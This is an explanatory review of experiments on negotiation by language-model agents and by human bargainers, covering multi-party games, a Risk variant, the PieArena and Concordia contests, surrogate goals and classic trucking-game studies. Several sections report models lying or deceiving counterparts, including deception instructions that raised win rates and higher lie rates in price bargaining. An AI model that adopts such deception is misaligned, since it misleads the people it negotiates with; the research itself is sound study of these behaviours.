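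Greed is unlikely to benefit the leader. If the talks fail, the leader gets its threshold score. A greedy leader succeeds a third as often as a cooperative one, so its successful deals would have to exceed that threshold by three times as much to average the same score. Greedy parties in other roles can do better, because the leader sometimes gives them more than their share to secure a deal.

Saboteurs with an assigned target lowered that party's score in the final deal. They were most effective when their preferences matched those of the leader and funder, which let the three form a coalition. Saboteurs without a target often made proposals so clearly against the majority's wishes that the other parties ignored them.

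*Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) points out that all parties in this game except the leader accept or reject the final deal automatically, according to their thresholds. A saboteur therefore has no veto and can do damage only by influencing what the leader proposes. As a result, the game tests how models respond to hostile talk but not to a credible threat.

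Abdelnabi and colleagues also made the parties harder to satisfy while keeping their preferences the same. As the number of acceptable deals fell from 55 to 30 and then 17, GPT-4's success rate fell from 81 per cent to 65 and then 30, even with cooperative instructions.

García and colleagues repeated the cooperative game with newer models, playing ten games with each. GPT-4o Mini succeeded in 80 per cent and Llama 3.3 70B in 70 per cent. They then had the leader write the final deal without hearing from the other parties. In many versions of the game, this worked about as well as a full negotiation, because the leader could infer much of what each party wanted from its name and the description of the issues. A model can therefore get a high score without negotiating well.

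### Alliances that players can break

Roles and preferences stay fixed in that game, and the final deal is binding. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) removes both features. In its simplified version of Risk, four players compete for territory. Each has a secret objective to control two diagonally opposite regions of a four-region map, and the first to succeed wins. Players can negotiate in private, share information, promise not to attack and send each other troops, but they can break any promise.

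There are only two diagonals, so any two players want either exactly the same regions or entirely different ones. Players with different targets can help each other for much of the game, but their interests conflict when one is about to win. Separate results for partners with matching and different targets would have shown how alignment affects the value of an alliance, but O'Neill and colleagues do not report them.

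Forty people from the researchers' university played 82 games, each against three models. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with models in every seat. The mixed group consisted of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast and three weaker models.

| | People | Mixed group of models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won (%) | 41.5 | 22.0 | 44.6 |
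| Negotiations that ended in a deal (%) | 73.5 | 94.0 | 96.0 |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer (%) | 56.3 | 67.6 | 79.8 |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises to receive troops, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Promises kept (%) | 65.4 | 70.2 | 77.7 |

The paper gives the people's deal rate as 83.5 per cent in one passage, but its introduction and full results both give 73.5. By either figure, people walked away from more negotiations than the models did. They also made more counteroffers than the mixed group, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

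People received far more promises of troops than they gave, and they won almost twice as often as the mixed group. Hard bargaining may not explain their success, because Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as people did while accepting more offers outright, promising more troops and keeping more of its promises. Like people, it negotiated with more of its opponents and was more willing to attack players it had negotiated with. Flexible alliances may therefore matter more than tough terms, or Gemini may play the rest of the game better.

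O'Neill and colleagues next gave one player at a time an extra instruction and tested it against unmodified models from 162 starting positions.

| Extra instruction | Games won (%) | Accepted without a counteroffer (%) | Negotiations with deception (%) | Promises kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 68.5 | 21.1 | 70.6 |
| Keep one partner throughout | 16.7 | 66.9 | 7.4 | 77.0 |
| Propose deals that favour you | 30.9 | 51.5 | 30.3 | 63.9 |
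| Ask others for troops | 30.9 | 55.2 | 22.9 | 69.6 |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7 | 60.6 | 83.0 | 62.2 |

A player barred from negotiating won only 12.3 per cent of games, so short-term cooperation is valuable even in a contest with one winner. Loyalty to one partner appeared to reduce wins, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Three instructions raised the win rate, with p values between 0.017 and 0.041. Because the study tested all three, the evidence for any one of them is weak.

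These gains depend on the other players staying agreeable. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal stayed near 95 per cent, so the player lost almost nothing by demanding better terms. If all four players followed the same instruction, they could not all win more often.

### Cautious and cooperative entries in the Concordia contest

The strategies in that experiment came from the researchers. In the Concordia contest, held in late 2024, 25 teams designed their own agents. Every agent in the official results ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2 9B. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

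The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages and played games such as the prisoner's dilemma on a reality show. The teams did not know the exact scenarios or the other players in advance. In some tests most players were copies of the agent being tested, and in others it joined a group of players with a different strategy.

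Smith and colleagues used five methods to rank the entries across all scenarios combined. The top five then played each other and a standard "rational" agent in a final. The table uses the teams' own descriptions of their strategies.

| Entry | Strategy | Places under the five methods | Place in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | Find common ground while keeping its own profit in view | 2nd to 13th | 1st |
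| hgyun_loss_aversion | Choose the action with the smallest expected loss | 5th to 6th | 3rd |
| SSCT_super_agent | Model the other players, with a fixed aversion to risk | 1st to 6th | 4th |
| larg_best_option | Reduce or avoid risk | 4th to 8th | – |
| code_agent | Maximise immediate payoff, with some reasoning about relationships | 7th to 15th | – |
| rational_agent | Standard comparison agent | 14th to 17th | 5th |

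The final places in the table are based on Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The three cautious entries did consistently well, although another agent with "loss aversion" in its name finished between 16th and 22nd. The cooperative winner's earlier results depended heavily on the ranking method. An entry called FairAltruisticV2 never placed above 21st, so concern for others did not guarantee success.

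The loss-averse agent in this contest is cautious in a different way from Benac and colleagues' conservative rule. It gives each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and picks the action with the lowest score, without assuming that the goals it likes will come about anyway.

One team described a manipulative agent, peace_agent, that repeated other players' stated plans back to them in altered form. No entry of that name appears in the rankings, so they provide no evidence about whether manipulation helped. The rankings also provide little evidence about which strategy would do best against opponents with strongly opposed interests, because most scenarios were designed so that an agent could do well only by finding mutual gains.

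The top-ranked entry in the first round, in2ai_megamind, was designed to switch between several personalities to suit its opponents. It came last by Elo rating in the final, where the opponents were stronger. As in the automated bargaining tournaments, an entry's success depended on which others it played.

### Warm and dominant styles

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger contest to study how negotiators talk. In it, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini and played each other in about 120,000 negotiations. One scenario was the sale of a chair, where only the price was at stake. The others, between a landlord and tenant and between a recruiter and job candidate, had several issues, so the parties could gain by trading concessions.

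GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and attention to the other side's needs. Warmer agents reached more deals in both kinds of negotiation and left their counterparts more satisfied. They also earned more points overall in negotiations with several issues. In negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned less than cold ones, and dominant agents claimed more value.

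Warmth therefore helped overall because it prevented breakdowns, even though it led to worse terms. Conceding helps in much the same way when interests are mostly aligned. A negotiator who looks only at completed deals will overrate toughness, because the comparison leaves out the deals that toughness prevented.

The contest did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written clearer ones or told their agents to prepare more carefully. Vaccaro and colleagues' statistical model includes only warmth and dominance, so it cannot separate the effects of a friendly tone from those of better planning. The winning agent combined conventional negotiation preparation with techniques specific to language models.

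### Bargaining over one issue or several

The benchmark *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, February 2026) compared negotiations over price alone, where the parties' interests are more opposed, with negotiations over several issues.

The benchmark includes 13 models, among them GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 was clearly the strongest when the models bargained with each other over price, but the leading models were too close to rank when several issues were at stake.

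GPT-5 also negotiated with business-school students at the end of a negotiation course. In 68 completed price negotiations, it took 60.3 per cent of the surplus on average. In 40 completed negotiations over a job offer with seven issues, the students took 53.8 per cent, which is not significantly more than GPT-5's share. The students had received coaching on multi-issue negotiations just before that exercise, so the coaching, as well as the type of negotiation, may explain why they did better than in the price negotiations.

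Several models lied more when negotiating price alone than when negotiating multiple issues. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate rose from 23.3 to 50.4 per cent, and o4-mini-high's from 6.4 to 46.8 per cent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that price bargaining relies on claims the other side cannot check, such as a rival offer or an urgent deadline. Models that lied more than their opponents took a slightly larger share, while models with a better reputation took a smaller share.

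These results suggest that a negotiator should be more sceptical of a model's statements when interests are more opposed. However, the scenarios also differ in subject, length and the amount of calculation they require, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of alignment.

### Redirecting threats with surrogate goals

None of these experiments tests how a model should respond to a threat. One proposal is to give the model a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what its owner cares about. Threats will still sometimes succeed, but the surrogate goal is meant to reduce the damage when they fail. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of giving a model such a goal.

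Suppose Alice wants $60 from Bob and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements that would cost his business $200. Bob's agent gives in to such threats 70 per cent of the time, so Bob expects to lose 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 200 = $102. Bob then makes his agent care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements. If Alice threatens to burn the money instead, the agent still gives in 70 per cent of the time, but Bob loses nothing when it refuses. His expected loss falls to $42. Alice's expected gain is 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 = $12 in both cases.

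This differs from refusing all threats, which would leave Alice worse off and might lead to a damaging fight. But Alice must believe the agent cares about burnt money. She also gains nothing by changing her threat, so she might still use the advertisements as her threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat, but did not test this.

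Their experiment, published in April 2026, used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. They wanted the model to give in to both at the same rate. They compared four methods:

- a prompt that explains the surrogate goal
- a three-step procedure that detects a threat to burn money, translates it into the ordinary threat and asks the model to respond to the translation
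- the same procedure with a model trained to do the translation
- training the model directly on suitable responses

The three-step procedure runs each step in a separate conversation, so the model making the final decision is not told that the original threat was harmless to its owner. That information might make it less likely to give in.

Direct training matched the two rates most closely. The three-step procedure did nearly as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. The procedure had fewer side effects than direct training. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the procedure changed the model's decisions by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for direct training. The simple prompt changed them by more than 10 points when the model answered without writing out its reasoning.

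The procedure did not work reliably with every model. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that it produced usable responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Before Oesterheld and colleagues adjusted the prompts, models also often gave in to pointless threats. The experiment used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were already old when the paper appeared, so current models may follow a simple prompt better.

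These tests show that a model can treat two threats alike. No model played Alice, so they do not show whether an opponent would switch to the harmless threat. Alice's and Bob's interests also stay opposed throughout, so the tests cannot show how the value of a surrogate goal changes with how aligned the two parties' interests are.

### Separating planning from tone, persona and arithmetic

To isolate planning, an experiment would have to keep the model, its role and the payoffs the same and change only how the model plans. Abdelnabi and colleagues came closest when they removed parts of the instructions from their cooperative game. In one comparison, they removed the step in which each party wrote a private plan for its next turn and was later shown that plan. GPT-4's success rate fell from 45 to 28 per cent. Worse arithmetic does not explain the fall, because proposals below a party's own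 threshold stayed rare, at 1.5 and 2 per cent.

But with about 20 games in each condition, a 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. When García and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4o Mini, the success rate was 70 per cent both with and without the plan. The plan may also have helped GPT-4 by improving its memory, because each party could otherwise see only the last six messages.

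More deliberation sometimes lowered the success rate. When Abdelnabi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write down three possible deals before choosing one, its success rate fell from 45 to 15 per cent. It tended to choose deals that scored well for itself, which the other parties rejected. Asking it to infer the others' preferences seemed to help, since success fell from 81 to 60 per cent when that step was removed from the best set of instructions.

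Zhu and colleagues tested a larger addition that tracked what each side seemed to want and planned the next round. In a job negotiation between two copies of the same model, the addition raised Grok 3's joint gain from 85 to 96 per cent of the maximum and Claude Opus 4.5's from 80 to 90 per cent. GPT-5 already achieved 96 per cent without it and hardly improved. Human pairs averaged 87 per cent.

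Better arithmetic does not seem to explain these improvements either. In negotiations with several issues, the addition made Grok 3 Mini more competitive even though its calculation accuracy fell from 80.6 to 62.5 per cent. But the addition combined planning with attention to the other side's preferences, so it is unclear from the results which helped. The gains were largest in negotiations with several issues, where a negotiator who knows what the other side values can trade concessions.

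The results of the other experiments have more possible explanations. Concordia and the contest run by Vaccaro and colleagues both kept the underlying model constant, but the entries differed in many ways at once. Smith and colleagues also found that agents did not always follow the strategy their designers intended. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, the instruction to seek better terms also increased deception. None of these experiments compares the myopic, conservative and threat-aware rules in the same model at different levels of alignment between the parties' interests.

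### Negotiating agents in use

Companies already use negotiating agents. Vaccaro and colleagues mention that in 2022 Walmart adopted a system from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations have adopted Agent2Agent, a standard that lets agents from different owners communicate, and that PayPal uses it in services for merchants. Neither paper gives results from these systems on how planning should change when interests are more or less aligned.

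Albayaydh and Zhao's experiment suggests that a company's choice of model could matter as much as the rules of the negotiation. They ran an auction in which the best strategy is to bid one's true valuation, whatever the other bidders do. One model bid its true valuation in all 30 trials, while another usually bid close to its valuation but matched it exactly in only 3.3 per cent of trials.

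## Experiments with human negotiators

Contests between people and language models compare their results but explain little about why people negotiate as they do. Psychologists have studied this since 1960 by varying negotiators' motives, power to threaten and payoffs. The power to threaten usually left both sides worse off, and goodwill led to better deals mainly when negotiators were also reluctant to give way. Many people failed to notice issues on which they and the other side wanted the same thing. None of these experiments assigned participants a planning rule, so we can only infer from their choices whether they were acting myopically, guarding against losses or planning around threats.

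### Threats on a one-lane road

Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss published the best-known of these experiments in 1960. Pairs of women ran two imaginary trucking companies, Acme and Bolt. *Resource Dilemma Games* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016) reports that each player started with $4 and earned 60 cents per delivery, minus 1 cent for every second the trip took. The quickest route for both was a single-lane main road. The trucks approached from opposite ends, so when they met, one had to back up. Each player also had a longer private road, but lost 10 cents on every trip that used it.

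The players shared an interest in avoiding delay and disagreed about who should go first. Suppose the main road takes 30 seconds when it is clear, and a truck that waits its turn needs 50. The player who goes first earns 30 cents and the other earns 10, so players who take turns average 20 cents a trip. In a standoff, each loses a cent per second. A player who wins after more than 20 seconds earns less than she would have by giving way at once. Holding out longer makes sense only if it persuades the other player to give way on later trips.

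Deutsch and Krauss gave some pairs no gates, some a single gate that Acme controlled, and some a gate each. A player with a gate on the main road could close it to force the other truck to back up, then reopen it and drive through. Pairs without gates soon learned to share the road, and both players made a profit on average. When only Acme had a gate, both players did worse than without gates, although Acme lost less than Bolt. When both had gates, both did worse still, so Bolt was better off when only Acme had one.

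In Nash's theory, gates would change how the players divide the profits but not the total, because the players would settle before using the gates. But Deutsch and Krauss's players could not talk to each other or sign a contract.

Ramsey's (1974) review for the US Office of Naval Research, *Social Psychological Threat Research*, describes two assumptions behind the experiment. The first is that people whose interests conflict will use a threat if they have one, especially when the conflict is intense. The second is that the target will see the threat as hostile and will resist or threaten back. The results fit both assumptions. However, deliveries paid the same in all three conditions, so the experiment varied the players' power to threaten but not how far their interests were opposed.

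It also does not establish the players' reasoning, because a player's earnings do not show why she closed her gate. She might have done so to get through first on that trip, because she expected the other player to block her, or to punish an earlier closure.

### Objections and later versions

One weakness of the experiment is its low stakes. *The Bamberg Trucking Game* (Nalis, Schütz and Pastukhov, 2018) describes the money as fictitious. Players who lose no real money in a standoff may care more about not backing down, so the results may overstate how much of their own money people would sacrifice.

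The experiment also cannot separate the effect of threatening to block the road from the effect of blocking it. Deutsch and Krauss defined a threat as communicating an intention to harm someone's interests, but a player with a gate could do the harm without communicating anything first. Every closure also used up time that both players were paying for.

In a follow-up experiment, Deutsch and Krauss let the players talk over headphones. PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023) reports that this made no significant difference to their earnings, and that pairs who talked more did not earn more. *The Face of Bargaining* adds that requiring players to talk helped only when just one of them had a gate. The content of the talk mattered more. In a 1966 experiment that Ramsey reviews, players did better after Krauss and Deutsch told them to propose fair terms, and talking helped more after a deadlock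 than before one.

Removing the private roads had a larger effect. Shomer, Davis and Kelley did this in 1966 and found that giving both players the power to threaten no longer necessarily hurt them. Players treated threats more as signals, and cooperation could increase in the short run, possibly because a player without another route can make a delivery only by agreeing with the other player. Ramsey concludes that the effect of threats depends on what else the parties can do.

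A threat can also help the person who makes it while hurting the pair. In Horai and Tedeschi's experiment with a competitive game, more credible threats and more severe punishments both increased compliance. Ramsey's review also describes a 1968 experiment by Brown, in which players who had lost face in front of an audience that mattered to them were more likely to retaliate. A negotiator who considers only the material losses from retaliation may therefore underestimate the risk of provoking it.

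In *Personality, Payoff Information, and Behaviour in a Two-Person Bargaining Game*, Mack (1969) found that knowing the other side's payoffs made no difference. Mack had 96 pairs of students play a version of the trucking game for 30 trials, half with full information about each other's payoffs and half with incomplete information. The finding may not extend to other negotiations, because the two players in a trucking game have nearly identical tasks and can each guess most of the other's payoff information.

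*Credible Threats* (2025), a theoretical paper, proposes that stating a threat can make it credible. Suppose Brook threatens to close a shared road if Ashby raises a fee. Brook would lose 2 points by closing the road, so by the usual test the threat is empty. But if Brook thinks Ashby believes the threat, Brook expects Ashby to back down and will be frustrated if Ashby raises the fee anyway. Suppose Brook then ends up 5 points short of what it expected, and values revenge at half a point for each point of disappointment. Revenge is then worth 2.5 points to Brook, more than the 2 points it would lose, so it closes the road.

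In this account, an empty threat can become credible once someone makes it, even though no material payoff changes. Benac and colleagues' threat-aware rule uses only the others' payoffs to assess threats, so it could miss threats that angry people would carry out.

### Why goodwill works better with firmness

Researchers have also varied what negotiators are trying to achieve. An "egoistic" negotiator wants the best result for themselves, while a "prosocial" one also cares about the joint result. Experimenters can create these motives by giving instructions, basing payments on the joint result, or telling people they will meet again. They can also use questionnaires to identify people who already tend toward one motive or the other.

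De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon (2000), in *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation*, combined 28 studies to test two theories. Deutsch's theory of cooperation and competition holds that cooperative motives lead to better joint results. Dual concern theory, by Dean Pruitt and Jeffrey Rubin, adds that negotiators must also care enough about their own results to resist yielding. The evidence favoured dual concern theory. Cooperative negotiators argued less than selfish ones, did more to solve problems together and achieved higher joint gains, except when their resistance to yielding was low.

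For example, suppose two towns, Ashby and Brook, are negotiating the route and timetable of a shared bus service. The route is worth up to 10 points to Ashby and 4 to Brook, and the timetable is worth up to 4 points to Ashby and 10 to Brook. They can settle each issue entirely in one town's favour or anywhere in between.

| Deal | Ashby | Brook | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet halfway on both issues | 7 | 7 | 14 |
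| Ashby gives way on both issues | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Ashby decides the route, Brook the timetable | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Two friendly towns that dislike arguing may meet halfway at once, which feels fair but wastes 6 points. If neither will accept less than 9 points, they have to reject the halfway deal and keep looking until they find the trade. Goodwill matters too, because two firm but selfish towns may each demand their way on both issues and try to wear the other down. If both towns are too firm and insist on 11 points, no deal can satisfy them.

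How much firmness can help depends on how opposed the parties are. In the next table, each town's main issue stays at 10 points while the value of its minor issue changes. The correlation covers all possible settlements of the two issues, weighted equally.

| Value of minor issue | Correlation of payoffs | Each town's payoff from meeting halfway | Each town's payoff from the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
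| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | −0.69 | 7 | 10 |
| 8 | −0.98 | 9 | 10 |
| 10 | −1 | 10 | 10 |

As the towns' interests become more opposed, the advantage of the trade over meeting halfway shrinks. In the last row the trade has no advantage, so a firm town can only take points from the other or cause the talks to break down. Firmness would also not help towns that wanted the same route and timetable, because their first proposal could already be the best one. Firmness is most useful to parties who want different things but are not directly opposed.

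A firm negotiator sets a minimum for the whole package and can accept a loss on one issue in return for a gain on another, unlike a player using Benac and colleagues' conservative rule.

The meta-analysis has some limits as evidence for firmness. Cooperative motives also helped in studies where negotiators' resistance to yielding was unknown. The results depended on how the researchers treated pairs that failed to agree, and counting only completed deals favours firm negotiators.

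Firmness also differs from the power to punish. De Dreu, Giebels and Van De Vliert ran two studies, reported in *Social motives and trust in integrative negotiation*, that varied negotiators' motives and their power to punish each other. They predicted that greater power to punish would reduce trust between cooperative negotiators and lead them to share less information about their priorities. Ashby and Brook need this information to find their trade. Unlike fear of punishment, which gives each town a reason to hide what it wants, a minimum of 9 points gives it a reason to look for a better deal.

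Negotiators who do not trust each other can still discover a trade through the offers they make. Suppose Ashby first offers to take the route and give Brook the timetable, a deal worth 10 points to each town. It then offers to take the whole timetable and settle the route 60 per cent in its own favour, which would still give Ashby 10 points but give Brook only 1.6. If Brook strongly prefers the first offer, Ashby learns that Brook cares more about the timetable than the route, without having to ask Brook or trust its answer.

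A meta-analysis by Yao, Brett and colleagues (2024) found that negotiators who more often made offers like these, which cover several issues at once, achieved higher joint gains, even after allowing for how much information they shared. In a separate study of senior managers, those with low trust made such offers more often than those with high trust. The managers who benefited most also tended to consider the issues as a whole rather than one by one. Distrust can therefore lead to a different way of finding joint gains, although the study did not assign people to trust or distrust each other.

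### Trust matters more as conflict grows

Balliet and Van Lange (2012), in *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation*, examined whether trust affects behaviour more when interests are more opposed. They collected 212 results from studies of social dilemmas, in which each person does better by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate. Some studies measured whether people expected their partners to cooperate in that game, while others used questionnaires to measure how much people trusted others in general.

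Balliet and Van Lange measured conflict in the prisoner's dilemmas with Rapoport's index K, where a lower value means more conflict. The table shows how strongly each kind of trust correlated with people's own cooperation. There are fewer than 212 results because they averaged related results from the same study.

| Measure of trust | Results | Correlation with cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations about the partner, all games | 142 | 0.58 |
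| Expectations about the partner, K = 0.50 | 18 | 0.45 |
| Expectations about the partner, K = 0.33 | 31 | 0.65 |
| General trust in others, all games | 60 | 0.26 |

Expectations accounted for about 42 per cent of the variation in cooperation when K was 0.33 and about 20 per cent when it was 0.50. But this comparison may exaggerate the effect of conflict. Balliet and Van Lange also fitted a trend to 70 results from games with many values of K, and its slope implies a drop of no more than about 0.1 between the same two levels. For general trust, only 25 results came from games with a known K, and the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance (p = 0.49).

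The link between conflict and trust remained after Balliet and Van Lange controlled for publication year and several other features of the studies. Controlling for year mattered because older studies tended to use games with less conflict, so a change in research methods over time could have produced the same pattern.

The correlation does not prove that trust causes cooperation. People who plan to cooperate may assume that others will do the same, or they may adjust their stated expectations afterwards to justify what they did. If people were mainly justifying their choices, the correlation should be higher in studies that asked about expectations after the choice, but it was 0.55 in those studies and 0.58 in studies that asked beforehand. Balliet and Van Lange also cite experiments that changed people's expectations and found strong effects on cooperation.

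These results fit the joint venture example, in which a firm should rely on its partner only if it is confident enough that the partner will help. They do not show that trusting people earn more, because people may act on their predictions more as conflict grows even if those predictions are wrong.

Balliet and Van Lange excluded negotiations because they wanted games with simultaneous choices and known, equal payoffs. They expect the pattern to extend to other conflicts and point to a 2012 study of couples by Shallcross and Simpson. In that study, people who trusted their partners were more accommodating when asked for a major sacrifice than for a minor one, while people with low trust were less so.

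Parties can also reduce their need for trust by changing the payoffs. Balliet and Van Lange give the example of a bicycle shop in Amsterdam that keeps something valuable from each customer until the bicycle is returned, which gives the customer a selfish reason to return it. Such incentives have a drawback for parties who will deal with each other again, because trust and cooperation fell in experiments that added them and later removed them.

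### Seeing conflict where interests agree

Negotiators who choose a sensible plan for the conflict they think they are in can still do badly if they have misjudged that conflict. Thompson and Hastie (1990) identified two such mistakes in *Social perception in negotiation*. The fixed-sum error is to assume that the other side has the same priorities, so that every gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. The incompatibility error is to assume that the other side wants the opposite on an issue where both want the same thing.

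In the bus example, Ashby makes the fixed-sum error if it assumes that Brook also cares most about the route. It then sees no reason to trade and may settle for meeting halfway, which gives each town 3 points fewer than trading would. Thompson and Hastie found no apparent relationship between the two errors, so a negotiator who avoids one may still make the other.

The incompatibility error can lower the pair's combined score or only one side's. If each town in the bridge negotiation wrongly believes that the other wants a late opening, and they agree to one as a compromise, they lose 6 points between them. Alternatively, Ashby might give up 2 points of toll revenue in exchange for an early opening that Brook wanted anyway. The total stays at 14 points, so someone looking only at joint gains would not notice Ashby's mistake.

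Negotiators often make this error even when both sides want the same thing. *Mythical Fixed Pie* (2017) describes a simulation by Thompson in which both sides had the same preference on two of eight issues. In 39 per cent of pairs, the negotiators failed to agree on the outcome they both preferred for at least one of those two issues. Those who did agree on it often thought they had beaten the other side.

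Mistakes like these lower negotiators' own payoffs as well as the total. Thompson and Hastie found that people who learned about the other side's interests early earned more than those who learned later. In *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, they report that people begin with the fixed-sum assumption, but many correct it as they negotiate. Those who missed or underestimated the chance of joint gains did worse than those who saw it. Better judgment may not fully explain the difference in earnings, because a cooperative partner could both reveal more and offer better terms.

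Sharing information does not correct both errors equally well. O'Connor (1997), in *Motives and Cognitions in Negotiation*, found that cooperative pairs exchanged information before reaching a deal, while selfish pairs shared little. This exchange helped negotiators settle issues on which they could trade, but on issues where they wanted the same thing, the outcome depended largely on their first offers. Negotiators who open by asking for what they really want may therefore discover at once that they agree, but a false demand made to gain leverage may hide the agreement.

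Friendship helps negotiators only under some conditions. In *Relationships goal incompatibility and communal orientation relationships in negotiations*, Thompson and DeHarpport studied pairs of friends with similar or different communal orientations, roughly how responsible they feel for other people's needs. Friends who had similar orientations and treated the negotiation as a shared problem were the most likely to benefit from their common interests. Friends with different orientations were much less able to identify compatible issues.

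In *They saw a negotiation*, neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators to notice compatible interests. Greater involvement made neutral observers more accurate, but made observers who favoured one side less accurate.

Nalis and colleagues redesigned the trucking game to test whether people would notice a way to help each other. Each truck's destination was close to the other truck's starting point, so a driver could collect the other company's load there and deliver it on the way back. If both drivers did this, they could deliver about twice as many loads as by taking turns on the short road. Helping took hardly any extra time, and a driver who helped lost nothing if the other did not, so helping required neither trust nor self-sacrifice.

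Only about a third of the 154 people who read a description of the situation found this solution, as did about a third of the 56 pairs who played it on a computer. Scores on tests of general mental ability did not predict who would find it. Nalis and colleagues kept the one-lane road partly to draw attention away from the solution, and they did not tell players that they could carry each other's loads. The players may therefore have recognised their common interests without knowing how to act on them.
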